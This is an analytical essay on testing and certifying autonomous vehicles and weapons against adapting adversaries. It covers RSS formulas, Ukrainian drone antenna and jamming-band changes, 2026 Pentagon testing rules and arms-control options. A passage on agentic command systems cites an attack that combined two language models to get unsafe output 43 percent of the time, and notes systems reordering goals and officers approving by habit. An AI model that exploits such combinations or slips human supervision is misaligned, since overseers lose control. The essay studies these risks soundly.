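Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a different kind of evidence, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They concede that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop a neighbor from swerving into it. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. To prove that a car does this, engineers have to write down what counts as reasonable. RSS is therefore a form of assume-guarantee reasoning in which the assumptions are about other road users.

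The simplest rule covers a car following another in the same lane. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), which uses the rule to guide an automated search for crashes, gives the minimum safe gap as

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*f² / 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

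Take two cars at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles per hour, with a response time of half a second. The rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 meters

The rear car covers 10.4 meters before it responds, and by then it may be moving at 21.5 meters per second. It needs another 57.8 meters to stop, while the front car stops in 25 meters.

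*Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, points out that there will be no crash if both cars respond as the rules require. But the gap depends on what the engineers assume about the front car:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 18 meters |
| 8 m/s² | 43 meters |
| 10 m/s² | 48 meters |
| It stops instantly | 68 meters |

At 68 meters, the rear car is safe no matter how hard the front car brakes. In city traffic, though, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars would confuse people and block roads. The 68-meter distance also assumes that the front car won't reverse. Few drivers would do that at speed, but an enemy might.

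The formula itself also has a weakness. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) explains that it compares only where the cars end up, so it could miss a collision that happens before they stop if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose a sports car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded truck that can manage only 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of about −11 meters, which implies that the sports car needs no gap, but without one it could hit the truck before starting to brake.

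*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states one of these rules and its assumptions, including a "no comet" assumption that excludes freak events. This openness is the best feature of RSS. A regulator who thinks the assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² is too low can say so, and engineers can recalculate the gap in a minute. The operator of a fleet that drives millions of miles a week can also check how often real drivers brake harder than that.

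### Situations nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to recognize an overturned truck. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers redesign or restrict the car to address known hazards, and look for unknown ones with varied tests and long drives until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case but lets developers choose their tests. They must state their assumptions and keep measuring whether they hold once the cars are in service.

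Both approaches suit roads because cars that drive far enough will eventually meet a rare hazard such as an overturned truck, but more driving does not reveal a situation that an adversary is deliberately withholding for later use.

The first global rules for fully automated driving follow similar thinking. A United Nations forum adopted them in late June 2026, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United States and others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what manufacturers must provide:

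- an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, with proof that the simulation is credible
- a device that records safety data
- monitoring and reports after release

The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft set no numerical performance standard. The American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't set one either.

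The rules come as a technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law, and as Regulation 185, which governs vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of Regulation 185 on July 30. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes papers from an October 2026 meeting in which officials address gaps in the rules. British officials found requirements in Regulation 185 that had no assessment method. Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to explain or reproduce a crash if a single AI model handles everything in the car from perception to steering. The European Commission proposed an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

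The Commission also tested signs that might reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What weapon testers can borrow

Near misses would be useful to weapon testers too. If a drone locks on to a bus and its operator then calls it off, nobody is hurt, but the incident shows how the drone could attack the wrong target. An armed force that records only completed attacks would lose that information.

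Staged release also works for weapons, up to a point. A drone could first fly with software that chooses targets but cannot attack them, while people compare its choices with their own. Its owner could then allow attacks in one small area before a wider release. Each stage limits the harm from common mistakes. But the early stages also show the enemy how the drone behaves, and the enemy, unlike the drivers around a robotaxi, may deliberately save its best decoys until the drones are armed and numerous.

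Weapon developers could copy RSS by showing reviewers their assumptions and checking them in service. If a threat model assumes that crews switch off their radars within ten seconds, every flight near a radar can test that assumption. Developers would have far fewer measurements than a robotaxi fleet collects, and the enemy would control the results of many of them.

Public incident reporting is harder to copy for weapons. Outsiders can check Waymo's figures against federal crash reports, and few people want to use those reports to cause another crash, but an enemy would study any report of a weapon's failure to learn how to cause another. Armed forces could still share detailed reports with cleared testers in other services and allied countries, who may be using the same software or the same poor stand-in for an adversary system.

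Waymo's safety record doesn't transfer to autonomous weapons, because other road users helped produce it, and crash counts alone don't show how much they helped. Suppose an automated car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and other people brake or swerve in time 99 times out of 100. The car will crash once per million miles. If nobody reacted, the same car would crash a hundred times as often, and an enemy would also try to provoke its mistakes.

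## How long does a test result last when both sides keep changing software?

A robotaxi company needs new evidence whenever it updates its driving software, but other drivers in a city behave much the same from one month to the next. With an autonomous weapon, the developers change their control policy, A, and the enemy changes its own, B. Either change can make last month's estimate of p(A, B) wrong.

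Developers know when they have changed their own software and can retest it before release. They often learn that an enemy has changed its software only when their weapon starts to miss, so a test result can seem valid for weeks after it no longer is.

### Four weeks of testing, eight weeks of service

Suppose an enemy makes a relevant change, meaning one that would alter the test result, every six weeks on average and at random times. Then

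chance of no relevant change in *t* weeks = e^(−*t*/6)

If testers spend four weeks on a drone and troops then use it for eight, *t* is 12 and the chance is e^(−2), or about 14 percent.

| Weeks of testing | Weeks of service before the next test | Chance of no change before service starts | Chance of no change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 51% | 14% |
| 1 | 8 | 85% | 22% |
| 4 | 2 | 51% | 37% |
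| 1 | 2 | 85% | 61% |

In this example, testing again sooner helps more than testing faster. The table's figures are also too favorable, because they assume that the testers start with an up-to-date picture of the enemy. If the testers built their stand-in from recordings already six weeks old, the 14 percent figure falls to 5 percent.

Real changes are not random, because an enemy may have no reason to adapt until a new weapon starts hurting it. The Excalibur shell, for example, worked well until Russian forces responded. The rate of relevant changes also depends on the weapon. A better satellite antenna on an enemy drone affects a jammer but not an interceptor that finds the drone with a camera.

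### How fast do drones change in Ukraine?

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes innovation cycles of weeks rather than months or years. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle typically takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks. Ukraine's military also reports changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. These are informed impressions, but the sources don't define what counts as a change.

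CSIS provides something closer to a measurement, by dating the satellite antennas on Russia's Geran drones:

| When | New antenna |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | A Russian unit with four elements, replacing an Iranian one with four |
| January 2025 | Eight elements in a circle |
| March 2025 | 16 elements in two rings |
| About June 2025 | 16 elements in a square, and Russian units with eight and 12 |
| End of 2025 | 16 elements in three rows |

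Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that a 20-element antenna was due in September 2026.

During 2025, then, a new group of antennas appeared about every 16 weeks, and a new model about every ten weeks. Over the 12 weeks in the example, the chance that no antenna change would affect a jammer's test results would be 47 percent at the first rate and 30 percent at the second. Both figures are rough because the dates show when a design became known, which may be later than its first flight.

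On October 15, 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran drone whose satellite receiver dated from October 8. Russia can therefore get a finished drone into combat within a week, but that doesn't mean it has a new design every week.

Radio links have changed too. Molloy reports that small attack drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300–400 up to 1,200 megahertz, and there were too few jammers at the front to cover the whole range. A jammer that passed its tests on the two old bands could still work perfectly and miss most of the drones.

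Some changes give plenty of warning. An Iranian-built jet-powered Shahed appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, but *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes jet-powered drones as a new challenge in September 2026, when Russia was using more of them. Ukraine had been getting closer to managing the slower ones. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine was intercepting only 50 to 60 percent of the jet-powered drones in early summer and 77.4 percent a few months later. Earlier tests of interceptors against slow drones were still accurate, but slow drones made up less of the threat.

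An enemy's change can also make its weapon worse. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. According to an apparent Russian technical report, the cause was an eight-element antenna made of two four-element units side by side. CSIS isn't sure that Gerans carried it. If they did, Russia had sent a faulty upgrade into combat, and Ukrainian test results from February would have been too pessimistic by May.

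### Retesting an update

Suppose a radar-hunting drone overlooks distant radars, so its developer lowers the signal strength at which it recognizes one.

The engineers start with a change-impact analysis, which traces everything the new setting could affect. The drone will find fainter radars, but it will also pick up more civilian transmitters, and it may turn toward targets earlier and run out of fuel. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual for testers, puts threat modeling and mission risk assessment at this stage. Before test flights of a drone flown by a neural network, one team used a structured analysis to find 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory safety reviews had missed, according to the department's guidebook on autonomous systems.

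The engineers next run regression tests, which repeat the tests that the previous version passed. These catch features that the update has broken, a common problem in the F-35's software. Computers can run most of these tests overnight. The engineers then write new tests for the changed behavior and run them in simulation, then test on a copy of the drone's real hardware. According to the manual, these test environments should resemble the ones in which troops will use the software.

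If the update passes, the developer releases it to a few drones in one unit while the others keep the old version. Comparing the two groups on similar missions shows whether the new version finds more radars and whether it locks on to more civilian transmitters. The developer adds any new failure to the regression tests.

The last safeguard is rollback, or restoring the old version, which the manual requires testers to confirm works. Rollback is harder for a drone than for a website because a jammed drone may be unable to receive the old software. The old version may also be useless by then if the enemy has changed its radars. The unit also needs permission to ground the drones.

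These steps deal mainly with the developer's own changes. If the enemy introduced a better decoy last week, the drone could pass every regression test and still attack the decoy. The manual therefore also tells test teams to request the latest intelligence assessment of threats, so that they don't keep retesting against outdated ones.

### Small changes with large effects

The number of lines of code changed in an update is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines between flights and flew safely, but changing a single digit can make a weapon much more dangerous.

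Say a drone attacks any vehicle that its software scores at 0.90 or higher as a military truck. Five of every 100 trucks score between 0.85 and 0.90, so the developer lowers the threshold to 0.85 to include them. If one civilian vehicle in 100 also scores in that range, and the drone encounters 100 trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the change adds five correct targets and 20 wrong ones. A regression test with 100 civilian vehicles would show about one extra error, which a busy team might dismiss.

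Small changes can also reverse the outcome of an interaction. In the booksellers' case, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. If bordeebook had set its price at 1.00 times profnath's, prices would have fallen by 0.17 percent a round. At 1.01 times, they would have risen by 0.83 percent a round and doubled every 84 rounds.

Retraining a neural network is a large change even if the code stays the same. Training adjusts millions of numbers together, so engineers cannot use a change-impact analysis to show that some of the network's behavior is unaffected.

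A sensible policy would set the amount of retesting by what a change can affect:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Screen layout or log format | Regression tests |
| Navigation software | Regression tests, then flights under jamming |
| Target recognition or the rule for attacking | Full retest, with wrong targets counted separately |
| Retrained network | Full retest of everything the network influences |
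| An enemy countermeasure that affects the weapon | New tests against an updated stand-in, even if the weapon's code is the same |
| A new kind of mission | Full retest in the new conditions |

The last row matters because troops find new uses for their equipment. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews learned to use it against moving vehicles and could judge for themselves whether it was working. With an autonomous weapon, testers would have to establish in advance whether it could adapt in this way.

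### Trials at the front

Testing a prototype in combat removes the need for a stand-in because the prototype faces the enemy's current equipment. According to CSIS, Russia tests improvised Geran parts in combat, puts the successful ones into production and drops the rest. Its factories make changes without lengthy requalification, and Russia accepts that a meaningful share of the drones in service are experimental. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian units whose engineers work directly with private developers to refine drone controls. It suggests that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but builds successful designs in larger numbers.

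Such trials can quickly reveal a radio that fails under real jamming or a launcher that tired soldiers can't use. Successes are harder to interpret. If five drones with a new antenna get through, the antenna may have worked, or the jammers may have been switched off that night. Launching old and new versions together helps to tell which. When a drone disappears, its developer may never learn why. The enemy may also recover the prototype and start working on a countermeasure before the developer has built a second one.

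Defense Daily quotes a saying among front-line operators: "If it works here, it will work anywhere." According to the same article, Russia stops Ukrainian drones mainly with electronic warfare rather than by shooting them down. A drone that gets past Russian jammers could still do badly against an enemy with more guns, or over an ocean with nothing to navigate by.

The ethical problem depends on what is being tested. If a new antenna fails, the soldiers trying it may lose a mission or be in more danger, though they may reasonably prefer it to an old one that no longer works. Testing target selection also puts civilians at risk, and they have not been asked for their consent. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly still experimental.

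In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) support using front-line units as testbeds, but only in "a controlled and reversible way". An attack cannot be reversed the way a software update can, so armed forces could meet that condition by testing navigation and radios in combat while an operator chooses the targets.

### Weapons that learn in service

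If a weapon learns during use, its software changes without anyone releasing an update. The Department of Defense guidebook says such systems are not yet widespread and that test results give "only a snapshot" of their performance. In its example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might barely notice the change until the vehicle refuses to cross a plowed field.

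The guidebook warns of gradual drift away from the required performance and of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The system is most likely to forget situations it rarely meets in daily use, even if they are very important. A drone that spends months over empty roads might get worse at recognizing a school bus.

Weapons that learn in service also create more versions to test. After a month of separate missions, a hundred identical drones become a hundred different ones, so testing one is weaker evidence about the others. An enemy might even teach them to ignore real radars, for example by repeatedly showing them decoys.

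There is a good argument for accepting some of this risk. The guidebook notes that trustworthy learning systems could have a significant advantage over static ones, which respond predictably to an enemy. But developers can get part of that advantage by collecting data from the whole fleet, retraining one copy on the ground and releasing it as an ordinary update. The drones adapt more slowly this way, but developers can run regression tests on each release. For weapons that learn in flight, developers should at least keep the limits on area, time and number of shots in separate software that learning cannot alter.

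### What the 2026 American rules ask of testers

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary, describes three memoranda the Pentagon issued on January 9, 2026. In one, a main purchasing criterion is whether the department can deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The same memorandum lists test, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The 30-day criterion covers AI models in general, most of which will never control a weapon. For a model that does, it would leave time for little more than the four weeks of testing in the earlier example, even if testers started on the day of release.

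*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), took effect on September 8 and requires more of testers. It covers software throughout its life, including software embedded in weapons, and treats testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". Testers must plan early, observe development, and accept automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence if these have "sufficient operational fidelity". Developmental and operational testers may share a test event but must evaluate the data separately.

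Continuous testing suits a changing enemy better than one large test before fielding, but it is hard to decide what counts as sufficient fidelity. A year of flight data from American bases may show that a drone's software is stable, but it doesn't show how the software performs against an enemy. The instruction also exempts research and early prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. A combat trial would presumably count as operational use.

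*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the same instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. AI can produce updates much faster than people can review them, so human approval could become the slowest step or a formality.

The third move concerns weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a September 28 memo directing reviewers to treat delays as operational risks. The memo also creates a shared store of hazard assessments for safety reviews and is intended to cut authorization times from months to days or weeks. This faster route is for "tested, validated systems", so testing must already have taken place.

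Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that under the corrected guidance, dated November 5, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction also removes a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular Pentagon lawyer. Recording the risk of refusal is reasonable, but Vincent mentions no similar record of the risk of approval, and reviewers have a reason to approve if they must justify only refusals.

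### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

The case for fielding weapons quickly is strong when people are already under attack. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones rose from 50 to 60 percent to 77.4 percent, so about 23 of every 100 now get through instead of 40 to 50. If a new interceptor accounted for the whole improvement, holding it back for a month would let through another 17 to 27 of every 100 drones launched that month. American software rules are slow compared with how quickly an enemy could change its systems. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a Pentagon guide, requires new capabilities at least once a year, and an enemy that makes a relevant change every six weeks on average would make about nine in that time.

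Schmidt and Guertin, who each ran the Pentagon's operational test office before its 2025 cuts, reply that less testing can slow the adoption of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. They also warn that a good demonstration or a contractor's report can create false confidence. They give no figures for how much adoption slows, and they are defending their old office. But Ukraine paused orders for the HX-2 after poor early results, which is an example of what they describe.

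Whether to release quickly or delay for testing depends largely on how the weapon might fail. If an untested interceptor misses, the defenders are often no worse off than without it, so a quick release makes sense. But if the interceptor might attack an airliner near the base it defends, a month's delay may be the smaller risk, particularly in peacetime.

Reviewers could also approve weapons sooner but for shorter periods. An approval could list the enemy equipment that the tests covered and expire after a set time, or as soon as that equipment changes. If an enemy makes a relevant change every six weeks on average, an approval would have to expire after about nine days to keep at least an 80 percent chance that no such change had occurred. Few test organizations could repeat a full test that often, but a short set of trials against recently captured equipment might be possible.

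## Could a certificate or an agreement bound the risk of interaction?

Reviewers who approve a weapon for a short period still have to decide what to claim about it. An assurance case requires them to state what must be true for the weapon to be acceptable (the claim), what testers have observed (the evidence), and why the test results support a claim about the weapon in service (the argument).

For a radar-hunting drone, the claim might be that it will rarely attack civilian transmitters in a war, and the evidence might be 300 trials without such an attack. The argument connecting them would have to be that wartime transmitters will resemble those on the test range. Everything the testers don't know about the enemy affects this argument, which is also the easiest of the three parts to leave unwritten.

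### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask whether current methods can support such promises. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources.

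The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 test practices. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted, and found eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken:

| Assumption | How an agentic command system could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behavior into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
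| Testers know the inputs in advance | The system chooses which sensors to consult |
| Links to other systems are fixed | An ally's system joins after approval |
| Repeated tests give comparable results | Two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The system carries its own inferences over from one watch to the next |
| The goal stays the same | The system reorders priorities after misinterpreting the commander's intent |
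| Parts that work separately also work together | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Officers approve a stream of recommendations out of habit |

Richard and colleagues conclude that test results may satisfy every procedural requirement without supporting a broad claim about how the system will behave in service. If methods mature, testers might be able to support narrower claims, such as that a system is acceptable for one role under stated conditions, or that a separate checker blocks certain forbidden actions. Where nobody can produce the evidence, the researchers want defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

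The study covers command systems but excludes rule-based software and conventional machine learning, so it doesn't apply to a Harpy or to a drone that only runs an image-recognition network. Most of the weaknesses it reports were inferred from descriptions of the methods, without testing any system, and classified programs may already have better methods.

The seventh assumption comes closest to interaction risk. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models and got unsafe results 43 percent of the time, although the models complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. Richard and colleagues want approval reopened whenever a new agent joins a team. In a crisis, a rival's weapon would in effect join the system without notice, and nobody could have tested the combination.

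### A certificate for an invented interceptor

Suppose a small interceptor drone protects an air base from propeller-driven attack drones. An honest certificate for it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Hardware 2, software 4.2, and no other |
| Permitted use | Within 10 kilometers of one base, for up to 15 minutes a flight |
| Hit rate | 264 hits in 300 trials, so at least 84 percent with 95 percent confidence |
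| Wrong targets | None in 600 trials with friendly drones and light aircraft nearby, so at most 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence |
| Proved | The software never orders an attack when its estimated position is outside the permitted area |
| Assumed about the enemy | Speed up to 60 meters per second, six drones at most, jamming no stronger than in the trials, no reaction to the interceptor |
| Basis for these assumptions | Nine captured drones, the newest built in October 2026 |
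| Expiry | After 30 days, or at once if the software changes, an enemy drone breaks an assumption, the interceptor attacks a wrong target, or seven of the last 20 launches miss |
| Owner | The base's air-defense commander |
| Not measured | Enemy modes never seen, enemy drones that respond to interceptors, the enemy government's reaction |

A reviewer can dispute each line. The limit of 0.5 percent, for instance, allows five attacks on wrong targets in 1,000 launches, which may be far too many near a civilian airport.

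If the enemy makes a relevant change every six weeks on average, there is about an even chance of one within 30 days, so the other expiry conditions matter more than the date. The rule about misses is one way to notice a change that intelligence officers have overlooked. Fewer than 1 percent of 20-launch runs will contain seven or more misses if the true hit rate is still 88 percent, but about 94 percent will if it has dropped to 50 percent. However, the rule needs a fair number of launches to work, and it detects only misses. Richard and colleagues describe the choice of such thresholds as one of the main unsolved problems.

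Someone other than the owner should probably also be able to withdraw the certificate, because a commander under attack has a strong reason to keep the interceptors flying.

The certificate bounds what the interceptor is likely to do under stated conditions. It gives no figure for interaction risk, and neither would a second certificate from the rival. Each would list the other side's behavior as an assumption. Both certificates could therefore be correct and the outcome still bad, as when two drones both climb to avoid each other and collide.

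### Ban, limits or better testing?

Altmann and Sauer think this gap is a reason not to deploy the weapons at all. In the 2010 flash crash, circuit breakers set up by market authorities halted the trading, but no authority could halt the swarms of two rival states. During the Cold War, people had time to catch false alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Autonomous weapons would remove that delay, and each side would have a reason to make its weapons react even faster. If nobody can test the interaction beforehand or interrupt it once it starts, a ban is a reasonable precaution. Altmann and Sauer also have legal and ethical objections, including that letting an algorithm kill people violates human dignity, so better tests alone would not change their minds.

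They consider a narrower agreement in which the leading powers limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and exclude nuclear weapons as targets. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability. But the ban they propose would take away even more capability, so the same objection applies to it. They hope that a ban's wider benefits would persuade governments to commit substantial resources to verifying it.

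In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explore more modest steps called confidence-building measures, such as notification and monitoring, which states use to avoid a war that none of them wants. They present these as ideas for study, not recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz still sees promise in them and notes that sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. These measures are attractive because they require so little agreement. Two governments that disagree about borders, alliances and the weapons themselves can still both want to avoid an accidental war.

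Defense officials and testers have expressed their position more in rules than in arguments. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. A good argument for this view is that weapons have always met enemies their makers could not test them against. Armed forces have managed that risk with trials, legal reviews, limits on use and commanders who can decide not to use a weapon. A state that gave up autonomous weapons might also lose a war to one that kept them.

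A commander's judgment is most useful before launch, though, and much less useful once two swarms are reacting to each other within a second. Even before launch, armed forces may not always choose caution. CNAS suggests that they arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind a rival.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, so research could narrow it. The three camps differ on whether people will have time to intervene, and whether states would keep to an agreement they cannot fully check. They may also differ on how leaders will respond to unpredictable weapons. Horowitz says the risks of AI might make leaders more careful about where they use it, at least in nuclear forces, but that there is too little evidence to tell.

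The rest of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agreed that a fleet of autonomous weapons would save 200 lives a year but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a war that killed a million people. Such wars would kill an average of 100 people a year, so the fleet would still save lives on average. Many people would reject it anyway, and no test result could show that they were wrong. In reality, nobody knows how likely a fleet would be to start such a war.

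A treaty on autonomous weapons is not close. A UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor beforehand, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. Talks will continue until 2028, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The consensus rule gives a veto to some of the states whose autonomous weapons are most likely to meet, so a limited deal between two or three rivals may come sooner than a treaty.

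### What could rivals agree on?

Each side in such an agreement gains by hiding what its weapons can do. Altmann and Sauer point out that a state could change its software back within minutes of an inspection, and they think no state would let inspectors see the software in the first place. Agreements are therefore more likely to work if they don't depend on what the code contains.

Let *N* be the number of encounters a year between the two sides' autonomous weapons, and *p* the average chance that one ends badly. Then

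expected number of bad encounters a year = *N* × *p*

The two governments can reduce *N* even though testers cannot measure *p*. Halving the number of encounters halves the expected number of bad ones whatever *p* is, as long as the remaining encounters are no more dangerous on average.

The most direct way to limit the risk of interaction is to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, such as demilitarized zones or the airspace around airline routes. A state reveals little by staying out, and changing the software doesn't hide a drone that crosses the line, although a rival may not be able to tell whether the drone is autonomous or remotely controlled. Banning all drones from the area would solve this but restrict military operations more. CNAS warns that the places with the greatest risk of escalation are often claimed by both sides, so a government may fear that staying out would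 weaken its claim.

Rules for encounters would be designed to reduce *p*. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment by their navies and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Its main advantage is that a rival can observe a drone's behavior without seeing its code. A state could still load different software on the first night of a war, but the rules are meant only to prevent accidents while both sides want peace.

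One possible rule is that autonomous weapons never fire first. CNAS says this could be stable if every country followed it. However, each weapon has to recognize correctly when it has been fired at. Suppose each side's software wrongly concludes that it has been fired at in one of every 10,000 encounters. Over 1,000 encounters, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one side will open fire by mistake. The other side would then shoot back, as the rule allows. Requiring weapons to withdraw before returning fire would give people more time, but some drones would be lost.

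Existing agreements have a mixed record. CNAS notes that incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. When China and India clashed on their border in 2020, they mostly avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, which probably kept the death toll down. Rules can also collapse when following them becomes too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

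Rivals could also notify each other before sending autonomous weapons into a disputed area, and set up a hotline for incidents. A notice would help the other side's crews know what to expect, but it would also help them prepare countermeasures. Governments would probably announce routine patrols but not any deployment they wanted to be a surprise.

Sharing test standards is easier. The United States already promotes legal reviews of new weapons without publishing the reviews, and CNAS suggests treating test procedures the same way. Such standards reveal little about any particular weapon, and a software update doesn't make them obsolete. But if the standards work, they make the rival's weapons more reliable, so those weapons are less likely to fire by mistake but more effective when used deliberately. Each side would also still be testing against stand-ins for the other's systems.

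### Could rivals test their weapons together?

Only a joint test would run the real A against the real B. Two governments could each deliver their control software, encrypted, to a sealed facility in a neutral country. Computers that neither side could read would run the two programs against each other in thousands of simulated crises, report how many ended in an exchange of fire, and then erase everything. If none of 3,000 crises did, the chance of an exchange would be below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for those two versions in that simulator.

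Altmann and Sauer describe no such test between rivals, and none of CNAS's testing proposals calls for one. Probably nobody has tried it.

The technology is not ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers AI in general, lists more secure versions of this kind of trusted hardware among tools that still need prototypes and stress tests. Even a secure computer would release some information. A government could submit slightly different versions of its weapon and learn from the results how the rival's software reacts, much as researchers trained programs to beat KataGo by playing against it. The facility could prevent this by allowing only one test, but then neither side could check a new version.

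The simulator would also need accurate data on each weapon's speed, sensors and range, which governments normally keep secret. Research on civilian AI has identified similar problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that working together on verification could expose sensitive information or reveal unknown properties of a system that would help a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that checking for the absence of one kind of weapon may reveal which others a military is using.

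A government could easily cheat by submitting a version of its software without the wartime reserve modes. The facility could issue a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, but inspectors would then have to confirm that the deployed weapons carried that version, and a state could replace it as soon as they left. Even honest governments would want to keep updating their weapons, so the deployed software would stop matching the tested version. A joint test would be most useful for finding accidental dangers, such as two defensive programs that each treat the other's evasive turn as an attack. Both sides would want to fix such a danger, and both would benefit from knowing about it even if they didn't trust each other's future software.

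Altmann and Sauer propose to avoid the problem of replaced software by examining what a weapon did instead of what it might do. Their treaty would require each weapon to carry a "glass box" that records the sensor data and commands exchanged with its operators. For each attack, the box would store a time stamp and a short code calculated from the record, so that later edits would be detectable. After a suspicious incident, the state would give the encrypted record to an international body, which could check whether a person had chosen the target.

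The glass box is meant to enforce a ban, but it could also help two rivals that both keep autonomous weapons. An article in Lawfare observes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. If a drone fired without orders, its owner could use the box's record of commands to support a claim that the attack was an accident. The other government would still have to see the record before deciding whether to retaliate, and believe that it was complete.
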